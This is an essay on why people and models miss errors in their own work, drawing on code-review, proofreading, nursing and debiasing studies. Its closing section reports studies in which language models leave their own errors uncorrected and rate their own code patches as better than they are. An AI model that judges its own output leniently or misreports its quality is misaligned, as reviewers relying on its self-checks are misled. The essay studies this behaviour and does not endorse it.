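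Her colleague can also object to things that are right. He may mark two correct figures as inconsistent because he doesn't know that the company changed its reporting period in March. It is hard to say from the published evidence how often outsiders raise such false alarms compared with authors, because error-detection studies like those above usually count only errors found or missed.

The analyst's own checking also makes her colleague's objections look worse. Suppose the report has 200 sentences, 20 of them with one error each, and he flags half of the faulty sentences and 5% of the sound ones. In the unchecked draft, he would flag ten faulty sentences and nine sound ones, so just over half of his objections would be right. After she has corrected ten errors, he flags five faulty sentences and nine or ten sound ones, so about a third of his objections are right. He is as good at checking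 as before, but she may conclude that he is being fussy.

She also has to decide which of his objections to accept. She can rightly dismiss his question about the reporting period because she knows about the change in March. But if he questions her figures for returns, she will judge his objection with the same misunderstanding that produced the figures, and may dismiss it just as confidently. Someone in the accounts department could tell her which of them is right.

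## Evidence from code review and other workplace checks

Some organisations decide who checks an author's work. Software companies in particular have had colleagues read one another's programs since the 1970s, and many keep records of what they find. These records are less useful than they appear for measuring how much worse authors are than outsiders at finding errors, mostly because the colleagues read a program after its author has removed the errors she could see.

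### How people check a program

Suppose the analyst writes a short program that totals each month's sales. She can read through the code for errors, or work out by hand what the program would do with an invented order. Programmers call this *desk checking*. In a more disciplined version, the *personal review*, she reads with a checklist and writes down every *defect* she finds, the usual word for an error in a program. She can also write tests, each consisting of an input and the output it should produce, and have the computer run them.

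In a *walkthrough*, a few programmers, including the one who wrote the code, trace small test cases through it together. A *formal inspection* has stricter rules, which Fagan set out in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) after trying the method at IBM. A team of about four goes over every piece of logic. A trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads the designer, the coder and a tester.

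Most teams now use a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read an author's submitted change on screen and comment on it before anyone merges it into the shared program.

### Where the rule against testing one's own code came from

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg argued that programmers should have others read their code, because those who see a program as an extension of themselves will try to prove it correct and overlook errors that are obvious to anyone else. He based this on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two beliefs clash and change one to relieve the discomfort. A programmer who is proud of her program can do this by not noticing a bug, and Weinberg added that all programmers recognize the symptoms in other people.

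Alex Groce, a computer scientist who admires the book, says it supports its claims with opinions, semi-experiments and anecdotes. He thinks Weinberg was trying to start a field and was clear about how provisional his ideas were.

Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, lists ten principles, the second of which is that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. Programmers know what their program is supposed to do and may not notice when it does something else. They don't want to find errors, or they worry about what a manager will think, and they struggle to switch from building a program to trying to break it. A programmer who has misunderstood what the program is for will probably carry the misunderstanding into her tests.

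The last reason is the strongest. If the analyst's misunderstanding of returned goods gets into both her program and her tests, every test will pass. The other reasons are psychological, and the book supports them with an analogy to proofreading rather than an experiment. Later proofreading experiments found a much smaller gap, if any, than the analogy suggests.

In *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of University of Auckland lecture slides, the lecturer objects that good writers revise their work several times before showing it to anyone, and asks how likely an independent tester is to know what the customer wants.

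By 1995 it was common knowledge that a second reader finds errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Brunskill and Samuel call this a "well-established psychological fact" in *Experience in Software Inspection Techniques*, citing only Weinberg's and Myers's books. Their own experiment, in which students inspected small programs, doesn't supply evidence for it either. They credit inspection with finding 60% of the serious errors and testing with 30–35%, but they took the 60% from past experience and calculated the figures for testing from it.

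Myers made an exception for correcting errors that somebody has already found, which he thought the original programmer does more efficiently. Wilson (2021), in *Mea culpa*, summarises a study by Zhu and Godfrey that fits this. In Java programs, people fixed their own single-statement bugs faster than other people's. Speed is an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a programmer may have been working on that part of the program anyway.

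Authors may also look for errors in different places than reviewers do. In experiments, students who knew the programming language LISP fairly well searched for a bug differently depending on whether they or another student had written the program. Their search method affected which lines they examined, but it made little difference to whether they could tell that a line was wrong once they had settled on it.

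### What Fagan and Myers measured

Fagan's most impressive figure comes from Aetna, an American insurance company, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors.

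Fagan's inspection teams included the program's authors. In his procedure, someone, usually the coder, explains the design in her own words while the others listen and ask questions, and the team finds most of the errors during this step. Suppose the coder is explaining that her program adds up every order in the file, and she stops because she remembers the cancelled ones. This would count as an error found by the inspection, although she found it herself. Fagan's figures don't separate such errors from those the tester spotted, and he had no count of what the authors would have found by reviewing the program alone.

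Fagan also compared inspections with walkthroughs. In later testing, a sample of inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample reviewed in walkthroughs. The code's author runs a walkthrough, whereas a moderator runs an inspection, so perhaps it helps to take control away from the author. However, the inspection teams also had assigned roles, checklists of common errors, and a moderator who checked that the author had fixed everything, any of which could explain the difference.

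In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers had 59 experienced professionals test the same small program using seven methods. Walkthroughs and inspections were only as effective as testing on a computer. The most effective methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings.

In *The best ways to find bugs in your code*, Burke describes what appears to be the same experiment. The program had 15 known bugs. The programmers found five on average, and nobody found more than nine.

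The testers hadn't written the program, so the experiment couldn't show whether authors do worse than outsiders. It did show that skilled outsiders can miss two thirds of the errors in a small program. If the errors one tester missed were unrelated to those another missed, two of them would together find about eight of the 15, which may be why pooling worked.

Part of the benefit of a review meeting may come from having an audience, as well as from having outsiders check the work. *The Art of Software Testing* rates group meetings above having programmers swap programs and desk check each other's. It argues that people like to show off by finding errors, and that someone working alone has nobody to show off to.

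### How much programmers find in their own code

The best evidence on code authors comes from the *Personal Software Process* (PSP), a method that engineers learn by writing a series of small programs. Vallespir and Nichols (2012) explain in *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP* that engineers keep detailed records of their effort and defects, so researchers can see the stages at which each defect entered the program and was removed by the engineer.

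*Quality is free* (2016) covers the last three programs of the course, when the engineers have learned the whole method. When they reviewed their own designs, they found 53% of the defects they had made in the design phase. They saved as much time later as they had spent reviewing.

Methods and Tools' *Personal Quality Management* presents the method as proof that engineers can review their own code, and it does show that authors can find their own errors. But no outsider reviewed the same designs, so we don't know what share of the defects a colleague would have found. The defect total also leaves out any defect that no one ever found, so an engineer who misunderstood the assignment and never learned of it would have an inflated detection rate.

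In *Software Testing as a Social Science*, Kaner (2004) calls the idea that programmers can't find their own bugs a myth. He cites Boris Beizer's estimate that programmers make 150 bugs per 100 lines of code. Finished programs have between 0.5 and 5 bugs per 100 lines, so programmers and their tools must be removing between 96.7% and 99.7% of them. These percentages are rough because they include every missing bracket that the compiler rejects, and perhaps some bugs that a colleague or a tester found.

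Still, Kaner is probably right about the general picture, and his numbers show how misleading a company's records can be. Suppose a programmer makes 150 bugs and removes 145 of them, and a tester then finds three of the remaining five. The programmer has found 97% of the bugs, and the tester 60% of those left. If the company records only the bugs found after she hands the program over, its list will contain three bugs, all found by someone else. Kaner concludes that testers should look for the bugs in programmers' blind spots.

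The shares that different sources give for reviews and tests are hard to compare for the same reason.

| Source | Who checked | Share found | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, at Aetna | Three to five people, including authors | 82% | Errors known after six months of use |
| *The Art of Software Testing* | Groups including the author | 30–70% | Errors known by the end of testing |
| *Quality is free* | The author alone | 53% | Recorded defects from the design phase |
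| Burke | Outsiders | 33% on average | 15 known bugs |

The outsiders did worst, but that doesn't mean outsiders are worse than authors at finding bugs. The program they checked had a fixed set of bugs, which may have been harder to find than the average bug in an engineer's first design.

### What reviewers comment on

In modern code review, outsiders seem to find fewer serious errors than developers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft, where developers and managers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Of 570 comments from actual reviews, only about 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. About 29% suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read.

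Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had similarly found that 75% of the defects reviewers found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews had no effect on what the program visibly did. They counted unclear or badly organised code as a defect.

Reviewers may report few functional errors because the author has already removed most of them, which would imply that authors are good at finding their own functional errors. But reviewers may also miss these errors because they don't understand the change well enough, which would imply only that outsiders are bad at finding them. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the code was the main challenge for reviewers. We can't determine which explanation is right by counting review comments.

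I expect outsiders to have the biggest advantage in judging clarity. An analyst who calls a variable "net sales" knows whether she means net of returns or net of tax, but her colleague doesn't, and his confusion is good evidence that the name is unclear. However, there is rarely an independent way to settle whether a name is bad, so researchers can't easily calculate a detection rate or count false alarms.

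Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, keep public archives of their reviews. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, by Rigby, German and colleagues, examined the policies of 25 projects and the archives of six. Such archives help researchers study how reviewers work, but they too start only when the author submits her code.

### Spreadsheets and medicines

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked sixty students to look for eight errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The groups only pooled errors that their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

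If the students had missed errors independently of one another, three of them together should have caught about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The groups fell well short of that, so their members probably tended to miss some of the same errors.

Panko's result also conflicts with the experience of Fagan, who reported that people found few errors while preparing on their own and many more in the meeting. But Fagan had told them to use the preparation to understand the design, while Panko had told his students to look for errors. In other studies of software inspection, about 5% to 25% of defects first came up at the meeting.

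Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an *independent double check*, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse asks, "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?", the check is no longer independent.

Independent checks can be rare even where hospitals require them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses made an independent one for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second information before the check that could have influenced it.

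Compulsory double-checking of medication doses had no reliable association with fewer errors. Where double-checking was optional, errors were less common among the doses nurses chose to double-check (odds ratio 0.71), possibly because the checks worked or because more careful nurses asked for them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors.

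A randomised trial gave a more encouraging result. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, using either a single check or a double check. All the nurses who double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 33% of the nurses who double-checked noticed, compared with 9% of those who used a single check, though that difference could have been due to chance.

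Even this trial compared checks by two people with checks by one. To find out whether the second check has to come from someone else, researchers would also need a group of nurses who each checked the dose twice. The experimenters planted the errors, so none of the nurses was checking her own mistake.

### Code that an AI tool wrote

Developers now often ask an AI tool to write code and then check it themselves. The developer is an outsider to the tool's slips. If it mistypes a column name, she has no memory of typing the right one to mislead her. But she checks the code against the same judgement that shaped her request, so she can miss her own mistakes. If she wrongly tells the tool to include returned goods in the sales total, it may do so, and she will approve the result.

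Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and about three quarters of them reported reading every line of AI-written code. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster.

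These developers were evidently not accepting the code without scrutiny. But they may have rejected some of it for being clumsy rather than wrong, and the study didn't measure what share of the errors they caught or how strictly they would have read their own code. The tools have also improved a great deal since early 2025, which may have made developers less careful with them.

Relying on an AI tool may also leave developers less able to check the code it writes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, do tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Because the library was new to the participants, the result may not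 apply to experienced developers checking code in a familiar project.

AI tools might make it easier to test whether people go easy on their own work. Someone who has accepted dozens of small suggestions may not remember which lines she typed and which the tool supplied. Researchers could show her a few lines and tell her, at random, either that she wrote them or that the tool did.

### What a clean test would look like

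To compare authors and outsiders fairly, researchers would need programs that still contain all of their authors' errors. The author and a colleague would independently review the same draft, with the same amount of time and the same reward for finding errors. The colleague would need to know what the program was for, or the author would find more errors simply because the colleague didn't know this.

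The researchers would then need to determine which comments were right. They could ask whoever commissioned the program what it should do, and run it on many tests that neither reviewer had written. They would count false alarms as well as errors found, and count slips separately from mistakes of judgement, because authors could easily be better at catching one and worse at the other.

No published experiment on code appears to meet all of these conditions. One reason may be that programmers correct errors as they type, so there is no obvious point when a draft is complete but unchecked. As a compromise, researchers could save a copy just before the author's first deliberate review. Engineers in the Personal Software Process already record what they find in that review, so researchers would only have to give the saved copy to a colleague and compare the colleague's findings with the author's.

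## How people can check their own work better

The analyst has reread her report twice and still doesn't trust it. People will advise her to read it aloud, print it out, argue against it, or pretend that a colleague wrote it. Each technique targets one cause of missed errors, and there is little reason to expect it to help with errors missed for other reasons. Researchers have tested some of these techniques by counting the errors people find, but they have tested others only by measuring how well people reason, which is weaker evidence of how many errors will be left in the report.

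### Reading aloud and listening

If the analyst misses "form" for "from" because she takes in too little of the print, anything that makes her attend to every word should help. Reading aloud forces her to say each word, and an awkward font should slow her down. Cushing and Bodner (2022) tested both ideas in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*. In their second experiment, people proofread some passages silently, some aloud, and some in Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font that its creators claim improves memory. Each passage contained one to five errors in grammar or word choice that spelling and grammar checkers tend to miss.

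In *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (Nebel, 2022), people proofread far better when they read aloud than in either of the other two conditions. Yet both before and after the task, they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally good for proofreading. People therefore can't rely on their own impressions of which technique works for them.

The participants checked passages that the researchers supplied, so the experiment shows that reading aloud helps people proofread in general, but not that it removes whatever extra difficulty writers have with their own text.

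*Improve your writing with these proofreading strategies*, from Athabasca University in Canada, is less favourable to reading aloud. It describes earlier research in which reading papers aloud helped people improve their content and choice of words, but not hear and fix their grammatical errors. The two findings may be compatible. Planted errors are usually ones that readers would recognise if they noticed them, whereas a student who writes "between you and I" because she thinks it is correct will also think it sounds right.

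People can also read aloud without paying attention. In *Thinking one thing, saying another*, Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues (2013) interrupted people as they read to ask whether their minds had wandered. People reported more mind-wandering when reading aloud than when reading silently, and their intonation stayed nearly normal while their minds wandered.

The analyst could have a computer read the report to her instead. It will pronounce what she typed rather than what she meant to type. The best test had students with learning disabilities write a first draft of an essay and then proofread each third in a different way. They read one third unaided, heard another read by a person, and heard the last read by software that highlighted each word as it spoke. *Effects of Assistive Technology on Postsecondary Students with Learning Disabilities* reports that they found the most errors with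 the software. The students were looking for their own errors, which makes the experiment unusually relevant, but people who write more easily may gain less.

Checking a text only by listening to it works badly. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), 12 blind and 12 sighted people dictated messages to a phone and listened to what it had transcribed. Both groups caught only about 40% of the transcription errors, though most participants had said beforehand that such errors were not hard to spot. Some errors can't be heard, such as "lost my site" for "lost my sight". In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people caught more errors when the speech was slower and had pauses.

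### Changing how the text looks

The font Sans Forgetica did not improve proofreading, and it doesn't seem to help memory either. In four experiments, Hall, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that people thought it was harder to read than Arial but didn't remember more of what they read in it (*Reading Information in "Sans Forgetica" Does Not Help People to Learn*).

More ordinary changes to a text's appearance have slightly better support. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed the research on text features and concluded that larger characters (up to a point) and wider line spacing help, while font choice matters little. They found few proofreading experiments and relied heavily on studies of how easily people read. They also warn that people may not proofread best with the fonts and sizes they prefer.

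Many writers insist on checking a printed copy, but 15 of the 25 experiments tabulated in Vitello (2022), a companion review also called *What impacts success in proofreading?*, found no significant difference in accuracy between paper and screen. Five favoured paper, and five had mixed results. Two of the five that favoured paper date from after 2000, so poor early screens can't fully explain those results. But the team with by far the largest samples in that period found no difference in accuracy in any of its four experiments.

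Noise may matter more than whether people proofread on paper. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* cites experiments in which a noisy room made people miss more errors of grammar and meaning, but not more misspellings.

In experiments on changing a text's format, people mostly proofread other people's writing, such as newspaper articles and textbook passages. These experiments therefore hardly tested the usual argument for changing the format, which is that it makes one's own writing look unfamiliar. Pilotti and Chodorow's results even suggested that a new typeface could reduce the advantage writers get from remembering their words.

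### Arguing against one's own conclusion

An analyst who concludes that a price rise cut sales could test that conclusion more strictly by *considering the opposite*, which means looking for reasons why it might be wrong. Rereading her work in an unfamiliar layout won't make her stricter about it.

Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) suspected that people become biased because they never consider possibilities that conflict with what they believe. Their paper, *Considering the opposite: a corrective strategy for social judgement*, reports two experiments with 150 participants, one on weighing new evidence about a social issue and the other on testing an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study as highly if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased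 as possible.

Simply telling people to be fair fails, which fits Pronin's account of the bias blind spot. They already believe they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific question, which they can answer without having to detect their own bias.

The same method helps with estimates. In a study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), experts were less swayed by a suggested number if they first listed arguments against it.

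None of these experiments counted the errors people found in their own writing. The closest is Herzog and Hertwig's study of guessed dates, but critics argued that assuming the first guess was wrong mainly made students change more of their answers. The analyst could likewise abandon sound arguments, so a better test would count those as well as the faulty ones people abandoned.

### Treating the work as someone else's

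Trouche and colleagues found that people judged their own arguments more strictly when they thought the arguments were a stranger's. The analyst can't fool herself this way, but she can try to think about her report as though a colleague had written it. Psychologists call this *self-distancing* and have tested it mostly on personal problems.

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) report three experiments with 693 people, in which participants reasoned more wisely about another person's problem than about their own. The paradox is named after the biblical king, who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. Wise reasoning meant recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing the importance of compromise and of how things might change. The participants were all in monogamous relationships and vividly imagined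 a relationship conflict, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Distance From a Conflict May Promote Wiser Reasoning*. In the second and third experiments, people told to take a distanced view of their own problem reasoned about as wisely as those considering someone else's.

In a later preregistered study, Grossmann and colleagues (2021) compared people who wrote about themselves in the third person with people who wrote in the first person or had no instructions about pronouns. They concluded that writing in the third person helps people reason wisely.

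These results are encouraging, but nobody can say what the correct response to an unfaithful partner is. The researchers scored qualities of people's reasoning, such as willingness to compromise, so we don't know whether the distanced participants made fewer mistakes. Willingness to compromise is considered wise in a quarrel, but it wouldn't help someone find errors in a sales report.

The better remedy also depends on whether people go easy on their own arguments because they wrote them or because they agree with them. Self-distancing should help in the first case. In the second, the analyst could imagine that her colleague wrote the report and still find its explanation convincing, because she agrees with it. Considering the opposite would then work better, since it asks her to set aside her agreement.

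### Finding out what one doesn't know

The remedies for gaps in knowledge are mostly practical habits, and there is much less experimental evidence for them.

One way people can try to catch more of their own errors is to keep a checklist of past ones. If an analyst has twice confused sales before returns with sales after returns, she can put "which sales figure?" on a list and go through it with every report. The checklist reminds her of something she has learned but may not think of at the time. Programmers who review their own code often use such lists, but the published detection rates don't show how many errors they would have found without the lists. The analyst's list also can't include errors that nobody has pointed out to her.

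People are also often advised to explain their work. Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, note that explaining material to oneself is an established way of learning it. It looks less promising as a way of finding errors, at least for someone working alone. When Trouche and colleagues had people justify each of their quick answers in writing, they gave up wrong answers hardly more often than right ones. A listener can ask about something the explainer has missed, such as what happened to the cancelled orders, which may be why Fagan's inspection teams found most of their errors while the coder was explaining the program.

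The analyst could also recompute her figures by a different method. Suppose March sales were $500,000 and customers sent back $40,000 of goods that month, so she reports net sales of $460,000. But the company counts returns against the month of the original order, and customers returned $65,000 of the goods they ordered in March, so the correct figure is $435,000. If she adds up the column again, or totals sales by region instead of by product, she will still get $460,000 because she is still subtracting the wrong returns. If she instead subtracts the refunds that the accounts department recorded against March orders, she will get $435,000.

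The $25,000 difference gives her a reason to look for the error, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong. A second method helps only if it doesn't rely on the same mistaken belief as the first, and she may not know which of her beliefs is mistaken.

### Why one remedy can't stand in for another

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | Familiarity | Errors found in supplied passages | Better than silent reading |
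| Text-to-speech with highlighting | Familiarity | Errors found in students' own essays | Better than reading unaided |
| Hard-to-read font | Familiarity | Errors found in supplied passages | No benefit |
| Paper instead of screen | Familiarity | Errors found, mostly in supplied texts | Mixed, usually no difference |
| Considering the opposite | Lenient judgement | Bias in weighing evidence and making estimates | Less bias |
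| Self-distancing | Lenient judgement | Quality of reasoning about personal problems | Wiser reasoning |
| Checklist, explaining, recomputing | Gaps in knowledge | Little direct testing | Unclear |

Suppose again that the analyst's draft has ten typing errors and ten errors from misunderstanding returns. She catches 90% of the typing errors and 10% of the others, so she finds ten in all. If reading aloud let her catch every typing error, she would find only 11. If comparing her figures with the accounts department's let her catch 60% of the errors from misunderstanding returns, she would find 15.

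A writer who leaves her report for two weeks may come back better able to spot typing errors. In Daneman and Stainton's study, writers who waited that long found as many errors in their own work as outsiders did. But she won't understand returns any better unless someone has explained them to her in the meantime.

The experiments by Roberts and colleagues also suggest that paying attention to words doesn't improve reasoning. Students read some passages aloud and others silently, then answered questions about them. In the first experiment, 47 students got 80% right on passages they had read aloud and 72% right on the others. But across all four experiments, reading aloud consistently helped only with questions about facts stated in the passage, not with those that required an inference. The analyst may notice a missing "not" when she reads her report aloud, but she probably won't notice that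 a late delivery would explain the sales figures better.

### When only another person will do

In principle, the analyst could find many of her mistakes of judgement on her own. The rule about returns may be in a company manual she could open at any time. But she has no reason to look up something she thinks she knows, and a colleague who knows the rule will notice the error without first suspecting it.

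Sometimes the information people need to check their work isn't written down. If a manager's request for a sales figure was ambiguous, rereading it won't tell an employee which figure he wanted, so she has to ask him. She also needs another reader to tell her whether a phrase such as "net sales" is clear, because she already knows what she meant by it.

People may also need someone else's help when they have tried to argue against their own conclusion and found no objections. The conclusion could be sound, or they might be unable to think of the alternative. Someone who already favours another explanation can help them tell which.

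For texts that are especially hard to proofread, Mouthaan and Vitello suggest using several proofreaders, giving them more time, and sending them shorter sections. This makes sense for typing errors, which almost any careful reader can help find. But someone who has miscounted returns because she misunderstands how her company records them needs a checker who doesn't share that misunderstanding. She should ask the checker how the company records returns before saying how she counted them.

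## Language models: the same error in the model's own turn and in someone else's

Most techniques for checking one's own work try to make authors read it as an outsider would. This is hard for people because they remember what they wrote, but researchers can easily arrange it for a language model by putting the same error, word for word, in either the model's own turn or someone else's.

### User turns and assistant turns

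A chatbot's language model receives the whole conversation as one long text. The program that runs the chat inserts hidden markers to show where each message begins and who sent it. The person's messages are *user turns* and the model's replies are *assistant turns*. Some systems also mark instructions from the developer, or results from tools such as a calculator. The model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from all the text before it, including the reply so far.

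If researchers type a wrong answer into an assistant turn, it appears where the model's own words would be. This is the *one work, one checker, two labels* design, and it doesn't require researchers to secretly swap forms or photographs.

Suppose the analyst asks a chatbot to work out March's net sales, and it subtracts the wrong returns. She can ask in the same chat whether the figure is right, or she can open a new chat, paste in the figure with the data, and ask there. The new chat is a *fresh context*, a session in which the model sees the work but not the conversation that produced it.

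### "1 + 1 = 3"

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 openly available models that answer without first reasoning at length. In one example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the assistant turn already contains the answer 3. The model continued from there by ending its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied that the answer is 2 and suggested counting blocks.

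Tsui used three sets of problems. One had 286 trivial questions like this. Another had 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions, into which the model GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The last had 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made. For each set, Tsui recorded how often a model still reached the right final answer, and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

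blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with it in the user's turn).

A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models and the blind spot calculated from those averages.

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" | Blind spot without "Wait" |
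|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% | 45% |
| School maths, inserted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% | 79% |
| Harder maths, errors by other models | 62% | 20% | 50% | 68% |

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across models and problems, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B from fewer than 1%. Two commercial models from Anthropic also had blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own, so it can't have lacked the knowledge.

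Every problem in these sets contains an error, so the results can't show whether models judge users' answers better or just object to them more readily.

The two arrangements differ in the position of the error as well as the name on the message. An error in the user's turn comes at the end of a finished message, and the model has to reply. An error in the model's own turn comes partway through a reply, or at a point where the reply could reasonably end, and nobody has asked the model to check anything. Tsui points out that the name and the position always change together in this design, so he limits the claim to conversational role. The experiments don't show that a model takes the "3" to be its own work.

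### Why a model leaves the error standing

Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see a reply correct itself. After training a model on a huge body of general text, developers train it further on example conversations. Tsui searched five widely used collections of these examples for words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The typical example contained none of them, and even an example at the 95th percentile had only one. People who write the example replies delete their mistakes before anyone sees them, and developers prefer polished replies.

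Newer *reasoning models* learn partly from long worked solutions that include false starts. The typical example had 30 of these words in one collection of such solutions and 170 in another. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they corrected errors more often in their own turn than in someone else's. Qwen3-32B, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, recovered from about 4% of the errors in its own turn with the mode off and 89% with it on.

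Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any further training. This is strong evidence that the models could have corrected these errors. But adding "Wait" to every reply might also lead models to abandon right answers, because the word suggests that something is wrong.

Tsui also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples of worked reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Nearly all of the examples were about subjects other than maths, yet the model improved on maths, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself. On the trivial questions, its accuracy rose from 14% to 62% when the error was in its own turn and fell from 80% to 68% when the error was in the user's turn. So most of the reduction came from the model getting better at correcting itself, and a little came from it getting worse at correcting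 users.

Tsui compared the internal states of two small models at the last token of an error, with the error either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and averaged the difference. When the error was in the model's own turn, shifting the model's state along this difference made it treat the error more like a user's. Llama 3.1 8B then recovered from 26% of the errors in the school maths problems, up from 2%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. It recovered from 65% when the error was in the user's turn, so the shift closed only part of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the models' states in this direction, so it seems to help in some other way.

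### Correcting an error without mentioning it

People can respond sensibly to an error without identifying it, and models can too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private reasoning. They kept only the problems where the model carried on without correcting the step, then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name anything wrong.

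In the comparison conditions, the same false step also appeared, character for character, in a user message, a tool's output, or a note in the system's memory. The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the reply explicitly said the step was wrong. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one of these sources reliably raised the share of explicit corrections, and the best source raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. On a set of ordering puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the false step in its own working, but did so 93% of the time when a user message repeated it.

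The share of right final answers hardly changed, because models often recalculated and got the right result without mentioning the false step. This would matter little to someone who wants only the answer, but 5 × 16 = 96 would still be in the working for anyone who reads it or passes it to another program.

Repeating the false step also draws attention to it, which alone could explain the gain. To check this, the researchers repeated the step inside the model's own working, and the share of explicit corrections rose by only 7 points. With the matching note in the system's memory, the label added 47 points. In another test, setting the step apart with brackets or a neutral tag, without changing the speaker, raised the share by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 for the memory note. So separating the claim from its surroundings helps somewhat, but attributing it to another source helps more.

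Chen and colleagues think that models have learned to respond to claims that arrive from outside, but have had little practice rejecting steps in their own working. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. But when the researchers asked it to point out any wrong value "by name", it did so for 33% of the false steps in its own working and 40% of those in the memory note, a much smaller gap than the 27 to 53 points under the other four wordings. With 30 problems per condition, it is hard to know whether the small gap was due to chance or whether a more precise request solves much of the problem.

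### Rating code in the same chat and in a new one

Developers often have a model write a change to a program and then ask the same model whether to approve it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in such situations in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The title refers to a model rating an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

In the main test of accuracy, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real bug reports from open-source projects. Each project's tests determined whether a patch worked. The models then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely their patches were to be correct. They did this in the same reply as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context with the patch in the user's message.

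The researchers used *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. A model that rated patches at random would score 0.5, and one that always rated passing patches above failing ones would score 1. Like d′, AUROC doesn't depend on how generous the ratings are overall. Adding two points to every rating would leave it unchanged, because the patches would stay in the same order.

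| Who rated patches written by GPT-5 | Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Later turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Later turn, as if its own | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |

The d′ values assume that ratings follow normal curves with equal spread. These figures come from patches by a single model, and the average across all ten might differ.

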